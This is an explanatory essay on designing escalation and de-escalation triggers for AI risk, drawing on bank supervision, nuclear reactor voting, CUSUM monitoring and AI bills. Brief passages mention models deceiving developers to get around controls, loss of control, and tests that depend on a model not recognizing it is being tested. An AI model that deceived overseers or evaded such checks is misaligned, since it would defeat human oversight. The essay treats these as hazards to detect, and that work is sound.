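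A one-strike rule is less disruptive when false alarms overlap, because the same harmless cases set off several indicators. PCA's capital ratios rise and fall almost together, so acting when any one ratio falls too low adds few false alarms, but also few hits.

Developers who want independent evidence need indicators with different weaknesses, not more tests of the same type. Summarizing work on AI incidents in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado note that some state-run influence campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems. These campaigns came to light only through national intelligence and investigative journalism, and more monitoring inside the companies would not have found them.

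### One danger or several

The lack of an alarm on one indicator is evidence against an alarm on another only if both measure the same danger. Suppose the company's three tests instead cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control, and a model is dangerous in only one of these fields. A two-of-three rule would catch it about 15 percent of the time, mostly when the test for that field detects the danger and one of the others raises a false alarm. A one-strike rule would catch it 84 percent of the time.

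A company should therefore pool its readings of each danger and apply a one-strike rule across the dangers. If one response covers all of them, the company should also add up their expected harms before deciding whether to use it. Suppose halting a model costs 1 unit and each danger would cause 100 units of harm. A single danger justifies the halt once its probability exceeds about 1 percent. Five dangers with a probability of 0.5 percent each would not set off any of their triggers, but together they account for 2.5 units of expected harm, which is more than the halt costs.

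### Corrections for many tests

A one-strike rule produces more false alarms as a company tests for more dangers. The standard remedy in statistics is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall false-alarm rate of ten tests at or below 10 percent, the company sets each test's rate at 1 percent. The overall rate stays within that limit even if the tests are correlated.

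The correction also lowers the hit rate. With a d′ of 2.12, cutting a test's false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 percent reduces its hit rate from 80 to 42 percent. That is a bad trade if misses are far worse than false alarms, and the correction ignores how bad each error is. The single-threshold formula has no term for the number of tests, so if each danger has its own safeguard, the best threshold for the biology test does not depend on how many other tests the company runs.

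Bukkapatnam and Karuturi correct for the opposite error, concluding that a model lacks an ability it has. If a model has ten dangerous abilities and each is tested independently with a 5 percent chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is about 40 percent. The Bonferroni correction lowers the permitted error to 0.5 percent per ability, so a tester who wants to rule out a 1 percent success rate needs 528 trials without a success for each ability instead of 299.

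They also derive a less strict correction based on the Simes test, which ranks the ten results by strength. It compares the strongest with the full Bonferroni standard, the second with a standard half as strict, the third with one a third as strict, and so on. By itself, the Simes test can reject only the claim that the model has all ten abilities. Identifying which ones are absent takes further steps.

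Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the decision. A company that publishes ten separate findings of "absent" needs a correction if it wants all ten to be reliable together. It doesn't need one if it releases a model only after ruling out every ability, because a dangerous model has at least one of the abilities, and the test for that ability has at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly ruling it out.

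The second policy makes it harder for the company to clear harmless models. A model that succeeds in 0.1 percent of attempts, a tenth of the unacceptable rate, has a 74 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without a success. Its chance of doing so for all ten abilities is 5 percent. A rule-out standard that works for one danger can therefore block almost every model when a company applies it to ten, unless the tests get longer.

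### What a combined score can hide

The simplest way to combine indicators is to average them, but low scores can then offset a very high one. Suppose a trigger fires when the mean score on five danger tests, each marked from 0 to 100, exceeds 50. A model that scores 100 on one test and 20 on the other four averages 36, so the trigger does not fire.

Likelihood-ratio weights are better in this respect because they give a nearly conclusive reading a very large weight. If 80 percent of dangerous models produce some result and only one harmless model in 10,000 does, the result adds 13 bits of evidence. Canceling it would take six negative readings from the original indicators. But that weight has to be accurate, and nobody can measure a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 on a few dozen models. It is safer to list the few readings that should always be enough on their own to trigger restrictions.

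Composites are also easier to manipulate. Suppose a developer makes one of three equal indicators useless, perhaps by training its model on the test questions. The two-of-three rule then fires only if both of the others do, so its hit rate drops from 90 to 64 percent, while the one-strike rule's drops only from 99 to 96 percent. A reluctant company can also adjust the weights, and outsiders may overlook a change from 0.3 to 0.2 when they would notice a missing threshold.

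A broken indicator can also get stuck on "alarm". If one of the three does, a one-strike rule fires on every model and soon becomes useless. The two-of-three rule still avoids false alarms on 81 percent of harmless models.

### How nuclear reactors vote

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when a reading such as pressure crosses a limit, but sensors can get stuck. A missed shutdown could damage the core, while a spurious one loses electricity and stresses the plant unnecessarily. Many designs therefore measure the same variable through three or four separate channels and shut the reactor down when readings from any two cross the limit.

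The next table shows why. For illustration, it assumes that each channel misses 1 percent of emergencies and gives a false signal in 1 percent of quiet months, independently of the others.

| Rule | Fails to act in an emergency | Spurious shutdown in a quiet month |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| One of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

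Requiring two of three channels to agree makes both failures to act and spurious shutdowns over 30 times rarer than with a single channel. Adding a fourth channel while still requiring only two to agree makes failures to act a further 75 times rarer but roughly doubles spurious shutdowns, which is a good trade-off for a reactor.

The fourth channel also makes repairs easier. If operators take one of four channels out of service, a two-of-three system remains. With only three channels, they have to decide how to count the missing one. If they count it as silent, both remaining channels must work, and the system fails to act in 2 percent of emergencies. If they count it as an alarm, either remaining channel can shut the reactor down, which reduces failures to 0.01 percent but raises spurious shutdowns to 2 percent. AI developers face the same choice when a planned test doesn't run or gives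 unusable results.

The voting applies only to channels that measure the same variable. Across variables, reactors use a one-strike rule. Excessive power, high pressure or low coolant flow can each cause a shutdown, so a loss of coolant flow can shut down the reactor even when pressure is normal.

Voting cannot fix a fault that all the channels share. If a shared fault disables every channel in one emergency out of 1,000, the system fails to act in at least 0.1 percent of emergencies, about 250 times the rate for two-of-four voting without shared faults. Engineers reduce this risk with sensors that work on different principles and with separate backup systems. An AI company has no such backup if its tests all rely on the model not recognizing that it is being tested.

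### The Federal Reserve's change from one strike to two

In January 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced a one-strike rule for large banks with a partial count. Since 2018 it has rated the companies that own these banks on capital, liquidity (access to cash), and governance and controls. Each of these three components gets one of four ratings, two acceptable and two deficient. "Deficient-1" means the firm's problems put its prospects of staying safe and sound at significant risk. "Deficient-2" means they already threaten its safety or have made it unsound.

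Until January 16, a firm lost its "well managed" status if it received a single Deficient-1 rating. Firms without that status face limits on acquisitions and new financial activities. Randal Quarles, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, called this one-strike rule the "ascetic principle", according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. A firm now loses the status only after two Deficient-1 ratings, although one Deficient-2 is still enough. The Federal Reserve's governing board also no longer presumes that a firm with one or more Deficient-1 ratings will face an enforcement action.

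According to the official notice in the Federal Register (2025), 17 of the 36 firms were not well managed in the third quarter of 2025. The notice estimates that the new rule would reduce that number to 10 on these ratings alone. But a firm also counts as not well managed if one of its banks has a poor rating of its own, and counting those ratings leaves 14. Relaxing one trigger achieves little if a correlated one stays in place, and here four of the seven firms that would pass the new test would still face restrictions.

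The Board gave several reasons. Vice Chair Michelle Bowman said in a Federal Reserve Board (2025) announcement that ratings should reflect overall soundness, "not just isolated deficiencies in a single component." According to the notice, experience since 2018 shows that a firm with one Deficient-1 rating and two acceptable ones is generally strong enough to withstand stress. A single component doesn't decide a firm's overall rating in any of the Board's other rating systems. In the system for individual banks, a bank can be rated fundamentally sound overall with one component rated 3 on a scale where 1 is best, but generally not with a component rated worse than 3.

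The old trigger fired often. At the end of 2024, it classed 23 of the 36 firms as not well managed, while the Federal Reserve was describing the banking system as sound. The Board also noted that in mid-2025, the firms classed as not well managed had capital ratios about 3 percentage points higher, on average, than the others.

The capital comparison is weak evidence of false alarms, because the rule was supposed to catch problems that capital ratios don't show. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had an above-average capital ratio shortly before it failed. Several commenters on the proposal noted that it would have counted as well managed under the new rule. The Board replied that the failure involved problems broader than the company's well-managed status. Restricted firms may also have more capital partly because they can't spend it on acquisitions.

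Critics also argued that supervisory ratings predict bank failures better than financial measures alone, and that firms would have less reason to fix a single deficiency. The Board conceded that the change might slightly increase risk-taking and slightly weaken that incentive, but considered the risks small because supervisors can still act case by case. It adopted the change six to one, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting.

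A one-strike rule suits these ratings fairly well, because a bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash. If the old trigger fired too often, the governance and controls component may have been the cause. Sullivan & Cromwell cite a Federal Reserve report that about two-thirds of the open issues at large firms in early 2024 concerned governance and controls. The Board could have addressed that directly by requiring more serious problems for a Deficient-1 rating in governance. Instead, it left the rating criteria alone and discounted a lone Deficient-1 in any component, including capital and liquidity. Keeping the one-strike rule for Deficient-2 limits the harm, but only if supervisors are willing to give that rating in time.

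In its economic analysis, the Board found that asset growth averaged 3.5 percent in the year before a firm lost the status and 1.1 percent in the year after, but acknowledged that the problems behind the downgrade could explain the slowdown. It did not estimate how often a single Deficient-1 rating had preceded serious trouble. Without that figure, nobody can compare the misses the new rule allows with the false alarms it prevents, so the analysis doesn't settle whether the change was right.

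### Compute as a first filter

In staged screening, an easily measured indicator decides which cases get a more demanding test. For example, Koessler and colleagues propose using training compute to decide which models get capability tests. Restricting a model only if it fails both stages is an all-of-two rule, so it produces few false alarms, but a dangerous model that passes the first stage never gets the better test.

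Suppose a compute filter passes on 95 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones, and a capability test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. If the two are independent, the results for 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, are as follows.

| | Capability tests | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 1,000 | 5 | 95 |
| Filter by compute first | 238 | 7.3 | 19 |

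The filter saves 762 tests and prevents 76 false alarms, but it causes about two extra misses. With a cost ratio of 100, the filter is worthwhile only if a capability test costs at least a fifth as much as a false alarm. The company can recover some of the loss by lowering the threshold of the capability test. It should do this anyway, because 20 percent of the models that reach the test are dangerous, compared with 5 percent without the filter.

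A filter should therefore be lenient, and someone should occasionally check what it lets through. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on advanced AI, has such a filter. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers of these models must set risk thresholds and assess each model against them if they also have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

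The bill requires a Commerce Department official to keep the compute threshold at the level that best separates developers who pose catastrophic risks from those who don't, but lets the official only raise it. If training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may need less compute, and the official could not lower the threshold to catch them. Raising the threshold leads to more misses, so a rule that allows only increases makes sense only if regulators are sure the threshold started out too strict.

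### One strike for a report, more for a shutdown

The FRONTIER bill also contains a one-strike rule for incidents. A developer must report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that any one of these has happened:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
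- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These are different dangers, so a developer should not be allowed to discount a theft of its weights because it still controls its model. Three of the four triggers also apply even if no harm has occurred. California's SB 53 has a similar list, but in the text published by Counsel Stack, unauthorized access to weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A company may never learn what thieves did with its stolen weights, so under SB 53 a theft could easily fail to set off the trigger.

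A suspension requires more than a report does. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model only after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This difference fits the cost formula, which lets a report rest on weaker evidence than a suspension.

The two responses differ greatly, though. According to the bill's summary, the largest developers must hire independent verification organizations, which must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers don't have to hire one, and their incident reports go to a Commerce Department official who must review them. The bill's reporting section requires no response beyond that review, so a series of alarming reports could lead to no further action.

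The bill is not law, so the triggers could still change. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, with support from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in late November, in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, that the bill's sponsors had released a revised outline but that Congress had not agreed on any bill.

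### Harms that appear only as patterns

A one-strike rule applies to each incident separately, so it misses harm that consists of many small events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined this problem by designing an escalation framework with eight criteria and applying it to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action.

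Their framework combines both types of rule. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control each lead to immediate escalation, even if no harm is confirmed. They took this idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even one case of smallpox. For any other incident, the assessor first checks whether it shares a root cause with other recent incidents and, if it does, judges the severity of the whole group.

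Grouping made a difference in two of the ten cases. In one, people used the image generator of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualized images of people who had not consented, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, below the 4 that the framework requires, but Gomez and colleagues rated the pattern as a whole 4 or 5. The other case was psychological harm to chatbot users. No single conversation would have set off a trigger, but OpenAI had estimated that around 500,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT.

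SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill both define a catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, so neither would add up 10,000 small harms with a common cause. By contrast, the EU's rules on digital failures at financial firms require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

Grouping solves only part of the problem. When Gomez and colleagues applied their numerical severity scale strictly, neither case reached level 4 in any one category of harm, even as a group. Each reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine them, so the decision to escalate both cases depended partly on judgment. Any one-strike rule has the same weakness when it is applied separately to several measures of one underlying problem.

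Some harms also never stop, such as distress among a small share of users, so a trigger based on the presence of harm would fire either permanently or not at all. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate of harm, as banks monitor fraud losses, and firing the trigger when it rises abnormally above a baseline. That would require developers to agree on definitions and share data, and there are still too few recorded AI incidents to establish reliable baselines.

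Ten hand-picked incidents can reveal blind spots, but they can't show how many false alarms a rule would raise in ordinary use. Searching for patterns is likely to raise many false alarms, because it amounts to running many tests at once. Suppose a company tracks 50 root causes, each producing an average of two minor incidents a month, and escalates whenever any cause produces six or more. In a month when nothing has changed, it has a 57 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to eight lowers that to 5 percent. But if incidents from one cause triple, the chance of detecting the change in a given month also falls, from 55 to 26 percent. Six is probably the better threshold for triggering a monthly review by a few engineers, while a rule that takes a product offline should require eight incidents or a second month with six or more.

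## When to lift restrictions

A company that has taken a product offline can avoid repeatedly restoring and withdrawing it by waiting until the indicator falls some way below the threshold that set off the trigger. If it restores the product as soon as the indicator falls below that threshold, a noisy reading can soon set off the trigger again. A thermostat with a single setting of 20 degrees would have the same problem, switching the heating on and off whenever the temperature wavered around 20. Thermostats therefore use two settings. One might turn the heating on at 19 degrees, turn it off at 21, and change nothing in between. Electronic circuits called Schmitt triggers use a similar gap between two voltages.

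Escalation triggers can have hysteresis, which makes a restriction harder to lift than to impose. The threshold for lifting the restriction can be lower than the threshold for imposing it, readings may have to stay low for a waiting period, or the developer may have to meet a higher standard of proof to get the restriction lifted than the regulator needed to impose it.

### Noise and lock-in

Suppose a regulator restricts an AI company whenever its danger score is above a threshold and lifts the restrictions whenever it is below. Each score contains an independent random error. If the company's true danger level is exactly at the threshold, each score is equally likely to fall on either side, so the regulator will impose or lift restrictions after half of all scores on average, even though the true level hasn't changed.

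Now suppose the company can lift the restrictions only after four readings in a row are at least one standard deviation below the entry threshold. If the true level is still at the entry threshold, each reading has a 16 percent chance of being that low, so any given four in a row have a 0.06 percent chance of qualifying. The drawback is that the restrictions can last long after the true level falls. Even when it has fallen to one standard deviation below the entry threshold, each reading has only a 50 percent chance of being low enough. Four in a row then take 30 readings on average, or seven and a half years if readings are quarterly.

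The table separates the effects of the two requirements. It shows the average number of readings before release.

| Exit rule | True level at the entry threshold | One standard deviation below | Two below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading below the entry threshold | 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One reading below the lower exit line | 6.3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Four in a row below the entry threshold | 30 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
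| Four in a row below the lower exit line | about 1,900 | 30 | 6.3 |

The strictest rule is slow mainly for borderline cases. A company whose true level is two standard deviations below the entry threshold is released after about six readings. A company at the exit line waits far longer and is soon restricted again, because each later reading has a 16 percent chance of setting off the trigger. It would spend more than 80 percent of its time under restriction even though its true level never reaches the entry threshold. A stricter exit rule does not prevent false alarms on entry, and it makes the restrictions they cause last longer.

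The 0.06 percent figure also assumes that the errors are independent. If the same flawed test produces all four readings, the error repeats, and the chance of wrongly lifting restrictions can be as high as 16 percent.

### Why repeated checks add up

A weekly test with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent has a 41 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. For a daily test, the chance is 97 percent. Repeated testing also raises the chance of wrongly lifting restrictions. In the earlier example with a cost ratio of 100, a dangerous model had a 3.4 percent chance of scoring below the threshold. If the developer retests it 20 times, with independent errors, the chance that it scores below the threshold at least once is about 50 percent.

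Anyone who monitors continuously has to choose which false-alarm rate to limit. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) distinguishes capping the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period from capping it over the whole life of the monitoring. *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring AI systems in use, considers the lifetime cap too strict for people who have a fixed period in mind. It offers a weaker guarantee, a minimum average time before a false alarm, which allows faster detection.

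The standard way to get fast detection is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Instead of judging each reading alone, it adds up the evidence:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + reading − k)

The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a limit, h. Readings are in standard deviations above normal, and k, an allowance for ordinary noise, is subtracted from each one before it is added to the sum. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the rise the user wants to detect. With k at 0.5, readings of 0.8, 1.5, −0.2 and 1.9 give sums of 0.3, 1.3, 0.6 and 2.0, so the sum climbs overall even though no single reading is alarming.

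With h at 5, this CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 930 readings and takes about 10 readings to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation. A single threshold with equally rare false alarms takes about 52 readings to detect the same rise. But the single threshold is slightly faster for a sudden jump of three standard deviations, taking 2.1 readings compared with 2.6 for CUSUM. A developer can use CUSUM to catch slow drift and keep a separate threshold for large jumps.

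Lowering h to 4 shortens the delay to about 8 readings but makes false alarms almost three times as frequent. For sums of log likelihood ratios, according to *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), setting h to the natural logarithm of γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings before a false alarm. The delay grows roughly in proportion to h, so for a rise of one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 4.6 readings.

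The gain from adding up evidence may be smaller in practice. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested detectors meant to find where a language model starts making things up, all set to the same false-alarm rate. Replacing a simple score with a better one shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens (words or parts of words), and summing the evidence with CUSUM then shortened it by another 4.5.

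A regulator can also use CUSUM to decide when to lift a restriction, by adding up evidence that the level has fallen. Suppose the regulator replaces the four-in-a-row rule with a CUSUM designed to detect a fall of two standard deviations, set so that wrongful releases at the entry threshold are as rare as before. A company at the exit line then waits about 17 readings instead of 30, and a company one standard deviation below that line waits fewer than 4 instead of 6.3. The CUSUM is faster because a very low reading counts for more than one that barely qualifies. This also means that one faulty reading can do more damage, so it is still sensible to require a minimum number of readings before lifting the restriction.

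*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* points out that when a trigger compares new readings with recent ones, the difference disappears once both come from after a change. If the number of AI incidents doubles and stays at that level, the alarm stops even though the danger is as great as before. Regulators deciding whether to lift restrictions should therefore compare current readings with the baseline from before the alarm.

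### Switching costs

The cost formula alone does not justify a gap between entry and exit. If a restriction is worthwhile above a 1 percent chance of danger, it stops being worthwhile below 1 percent, provided the estimate accounts for all the evidence so far. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1989 that switching costs are enough to justify a gap. In his example, a firm pays to enter a market and pays again to leave. The firm should enter only when the price is well above its running costs, and leave only when the price is well below them, because the price might reverse and make the move a waste.

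The same reasoning applies to a restriction that costs 1 unit a month and would prevent 20 units of harm a month if the model is dangerous. Without switching costs, the developer should restrict the model whenever the probability of danger, p, is above 5 percent. Now suppose that imposing or lifting the restriction costs 6 units and that the developer decides once a year:

impose if 12 × (20p − 1) > 6, so p > 7.5 percent

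lift if 12 × (1 − 20p) > 6, so p < 2.5 percent

When p is between 2.5 and 7.5 percent, the developer should leave restrictions as they are. If the developer can decide at any time and p moves unpredictably, waiting has option value, which widens the gap between the two thresholds. Even small switching costs matter. Dixit later found that when these costs are small, the gap shrinks only with their cube root, so making them a thousand times smaller narrows it about tenfold.

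In Dixit's argument, switching costs lower the exit threshold but also raise the entry threshold, so anyone who uses them to defend lifting restrictions slowly must also accept imposing them slowly. The case for being stricter about exits than entries depends on exits being harder to undo. A safeguard added to a model on the company's own servers is usually easy to remove, but publishing the model's weights is irreversible. A reversible step, such as giving more customers access, needs a much smaller gap between the two thresholds.

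### Exit rules in the United States and India

The best-known waiting period in the US prompt corrective action (PCA) law applies to a bank's parent company. The law requires a company that controls an undercapitalized bank to guarantee that the bank will follow its recovery plan, with liability of at most 5 percent of the bank's assets. The guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalized, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. The law sets no similar waiting period for lifting the limits on the bank's own growth and expansion, which apply while it is undercapitalized.

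The law is much stricter about sparing a bank in the lowest category from receivership after its deadline has passed. The U.S. Code requires the bank to have positive net worth, to have substantially complied with a recovery plan, to be profitable or have sustainably rising earnings, and to be reducing its share of bad loans. It also requires the certification by both agency heads. By contrast, falling short on one capital ratio is enough to move a bank to a lower category.

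The Reserve Bank of India's *Revised Prompt Corrective Action (PCA) Framework for Banks* (2017) set thresholds for capital, bad loans, profits and leverage. Breaching any one was enough for a bank to enter the framework, but the framework didn't say how a bank could leave. Without a written exit rule, exits depended on the central bank's own assessment of several measures, according to CARE Ratings' *RBI Issues Revised PCA Framework* (2021).

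By late 2018, 11 of India's 21 listed state-run banks were under PCA, and a general election was due by the following May. The government wanted more lending before the vote and was using its nominees on the central bank's board to press for looser limits, according to *Indian central bank delays discussing easing curbs despite government pressure* (Choudhury, 2018). In November the board referred the question to its supervision committee, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Relaxation of norms for PSBs under PCA framework* (2018). Governor Urjit Patel left in December, and BloombergQuint's *RBI Releases Three More Banks From PCA Framework* lists PCA among the many disputes that led to his departure.

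The central bank began releasing banks weeks later. The RBI's *Prompt Corrective Action Framework* (2019), a press release from January 31, cites one quarter's results and written commitments as grounds for releasing two banks that were still making losses. The central bank also released a third, Oriental Bank of Commerce. That bank's published share of bad loans, after provisions, was 7.15 percent, above the 6 percent threshold, but new government capital had since brought the figure down. On February 26 the central bank released three more, including two that had received about 160 billion rupees from the government five days earlier, according to the RBI's *Prompt Corrective Action (PCA) Framework* (2019).

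The new capital did make these banks safer, but one good quarter just after a rescue doesn't show that the improvement will last. We can't tell from their later record whether the exits were premature, because the government merged Oriental and the two banks rescued in February into larger banks in 2020.

India has had a written exit rule since January 2022. Under the *Prompt Corrective Action (PCA) Framework for Scheduled Commercial Banks* (2021), the RBI will consider an exit after four consecutive quarterly statements without a breach, one of them annual and audited. The RBI must also be satisfied with the bank's condition, including the sustainability of its profits. Oriental could not have left in January 2019 under this rule. The framework no longer uses profits as an entry indicator, so losses alone can't put a bank under PCA, but they may now prevent its exit.

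### Did the restrictions starve the economy of credit?

Whether the Indian government was right to want faster exits depends partly on how much economic harm the restrictions did. Acharya (2018), then a deputy governor of the central bank, argued in the speech *Prompt Corrective Action* that healthier banks were more than making up for the decline in lending by restricted banks. Total credit was growing at close to or above 10 percent a year. Acharya also warned against loosening the rules midway.

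Later evidence mostly supports Acharya's argument, although some firms lost a great deal. Bhamidipati, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Credit Supply Shocks, Reallocation, and Real Economic Outcomes*, matched corporate loans from 2013 to 2019 with firms' accounts. They compared how lending changed at banks that entered the two stricter tiers of PCA with how it changed at other banks. The restricted banks mainly cut lending to high-risk firms, defined as those with profits of less than twice their interest payments. Among high-risk firms with close ties to restricted banks, sales fell by 18 percent and salaries by about 12 percent, and few could replace the lost credit with loans from non-bank lenders. Low-risk firms in the affected industries received more credit and invested more, and productivity in those industries rose modestly.

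The false-alarm cost of these restrictions to the economy as a whole was therefore probably lower than the government feared. But some of the losses probably fell on firms with thin profits that would have recovered. Bhamidipati and colleagues measured the effect of imposing restrictions, not of lifting them, so their results don't show how long the restrictions should have lasted.

They also report that PCA had little success in its early years because banks' accounts overstated their health. A rule that lifts restrictions after a set number of good quarters depends on accurate accounts, which is a reason to require at least one audited statement.

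### The six-month wait in EU law

Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, a provider can ask the European Commission to reassess whether a model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk still does. The provider must wait at least six months after the designation and give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since. The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

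| | Waiting period | Proof required | Lower exit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US PCA | Four quarters, for the parent's guarantee only | Four conditions and two certifications to avoid receivership | No |
| Indian PCA since 2022 | Four quarters without a breach | One audited statement and the supervisor's judgment | No |
| EU AI Act | Six months before a request | New reasons since the designation | No |

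The EU rule works better for a model whose circumstances have changed than for one the Commission misjudged at the start. A provider who discovers an old mistake has to argue that the discovery is a new reason and still has to wait six months, by which time a newer model may well have replaced the one in dispute. A faster route for proven errors would do little harm, because a waiting period protects against noise and temporary improvements, and a proven error in the original measurement is neither.

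This exit rule doesn't cover models classified because of the computation used to train them. Their providers can argue from the start that a model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but they have to substantiate the claim. Waiting would not help them, because the computation used to train a model never falls.

### Buffers that regulators can release quickly

Some bank rules are easier to relax than to tighten. Since the 2008 crisis, international standards have required banks to build up buffers of extra capital in good times to use in bad ones. Acharya describes two of these buffers. Banks can draw down the capital conservation buffer under stress, though they then face limits on dividends and need a plan to rebuild it. Regulators raise the countercyclical buffer when credit is growing too fast. They normally announce an increase up to a year ahead, but a cut takes effect immediately.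 In March 2020, as the pandemic hit, the Bank of England cut its countercyclical buffer rate from 1 percent to zero.

Quick release makes sense here because the restriction does much more harm in a crisis. A bank that has to keep its capital ratio up while making losses will cut lending, which deepens the downturn. In the cost formula, this raises the cost of a false alarm, so the threshold for keeping the restriction rises too. A PCA restriction, in contrast, responds to weakness in one bank, and lifting it during a crisis would let that bank take more risks when it is least able to absorb losses.

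A developer could also need to lift an AI restriction quickly. A model withheld because it is good at cyberattacks might be most valuable to defenders during a wave of attacks. Unlike bank capital, the model could also help the attackers, so the developer would do better to arrange emergency access for vetted defenders beforehand than to open the model to everyone.

### What could justify relief for an AI model

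A weak bank can recover by raising capital, but a released model seldom becomes less capable. Its weights stay the same while users find better prompts and tools for it. Waiting for four good test results in a row therefore makes little sense, and a developer needs other grounds for lifting restrictions. There is usually no drop in capability to detect, and each retest gives a dangerous model another chance to pass by luck. Further training can suppress an ability, but testers then have to check that more training won't bring it back.

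**Better safeguards** can mean that a developer no longer needs the same restriction, even though the classification stays the same, as with OpenAI's High level. The improvement may have to be very large. To bring the harm from public access to Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, better filters would have to prevent more than 97 percent of the harm that Anterola and colleagues expect ordinary safety filters to let through.

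A period without incidents is weak evidence that safeguards are good enough. If 90 days pass without a breach, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence only that breaches happen less than about once a month. Ruling out a rate of one a year takes three years without a breach, even if attackers try equally hard throughout. Developers who want to relax a restriction sooner need tests in which experts try to break the safeguards.

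It also helps if the regulator says which safeguards would be enough to lift a restriction. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then published a list of changes OpenAI had to make. It lifted the block about four weeks after imposing it, once OpenAI had met its main demands.

A company should lift a restriction if the high score that triggered it turns out to reflect a grading error or test questions that were in the training data, unless other evidence supports the restriction. But companies may look for errors only in results they dislike. They should check a sample of their reassuring results just as carefully, preferably with an outsider choosing the sample.

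Stronger defenses in society, such as patched software, screening of synthetic DNA orders or vaccine stockpiles, can make the same model less dangerous. If the threshold is based on expected harm, as Google DeepMind's is for cyberattacks, the model's classification can then be lowered. If the threshold is based on capability alone, better defenses can't lower the classification unless someone rewrites the threshold.

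If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, restricting another one prevents less harm, so a miss costs less relative to a false alarm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards in such a case. It would have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Without these conditions, each developer could cite the others' weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own, until none had any left.

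### What developers have committed to

Developers' frameworks contain much more about raising a classification than about lowering one. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, it said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. That is a clear reason to lift restrictions, but the statement doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. Anthropic's promise to hold back development while it has a significant lead also ends if it loses that lead, but losing the lead doesn't make the model any safer.

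Companies can also lower a model's classification by redefining the threshold, as Anthropic may have done for some models when it revised its weapons threshold in May 2026. An exit rule is of little use if rewriting the threshold is easier than satisfying the rule. A company could address this by requiring the same standard of proof for rewriting a threshold as for satisfying the exit rule.

The order in which a developer lifts restrictions matters because the last step may be permanent. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 language model over fears of misuse. It published larger and larger versions over the next nine months while looking for signs of misuse, and released the full model in November. This gave it time to learn between steps, but it could not have recalled any version once people had downloaded it. A company that keeps its weights private can expand access from its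 own staff to vetted customers and then to the public, and go back a step if something goes wrong. It should save its strictest standard of proof for publishing the weights.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A restriction triggered by a false alarm can last for years if nobody has to reconsider it. One remedy is an expiry date, after which the restriction ends unless someone renews it. OpenAI's two-week pause in training was a restriction of limited length. Another remedy is a scheduled review, after which the restriction continues unless someone lifts it. If the reviewers are late, short of staff or unable to agree, the restriction ends under an expiry date but continues under a scheduled review.

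Suppose a regulator has restricted 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and its reviewers correctly settle half the cases by the deadline. That leaves 5 dangerous models and 45 harmless ones unsettled. An expiry date frees all 50, while a scheduled review keeps them restricted. The expiry date is better only if wrongly freeing a dangerous model does less than 9 times as much harm as wrongly restricting a harmless one for another term. For catastrophic dangers the ratio is probably much higher, so a review is safer unless the restriction is very burdensome. A compromise is to let an unreviewed restriction drop by one level instead of ending.

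Expiry dates can also apply to leniency. If a US supervisor chooses an alternative to receivership for a critically undercapitalized bank, it has to justify the choice again every 90 days. An AI regulator could do the same with exemptions, such as permission to keep a model in use while the developer repairs a safeguard. If the reviewers were late, the exemption would lapse and the restriction would take effect.

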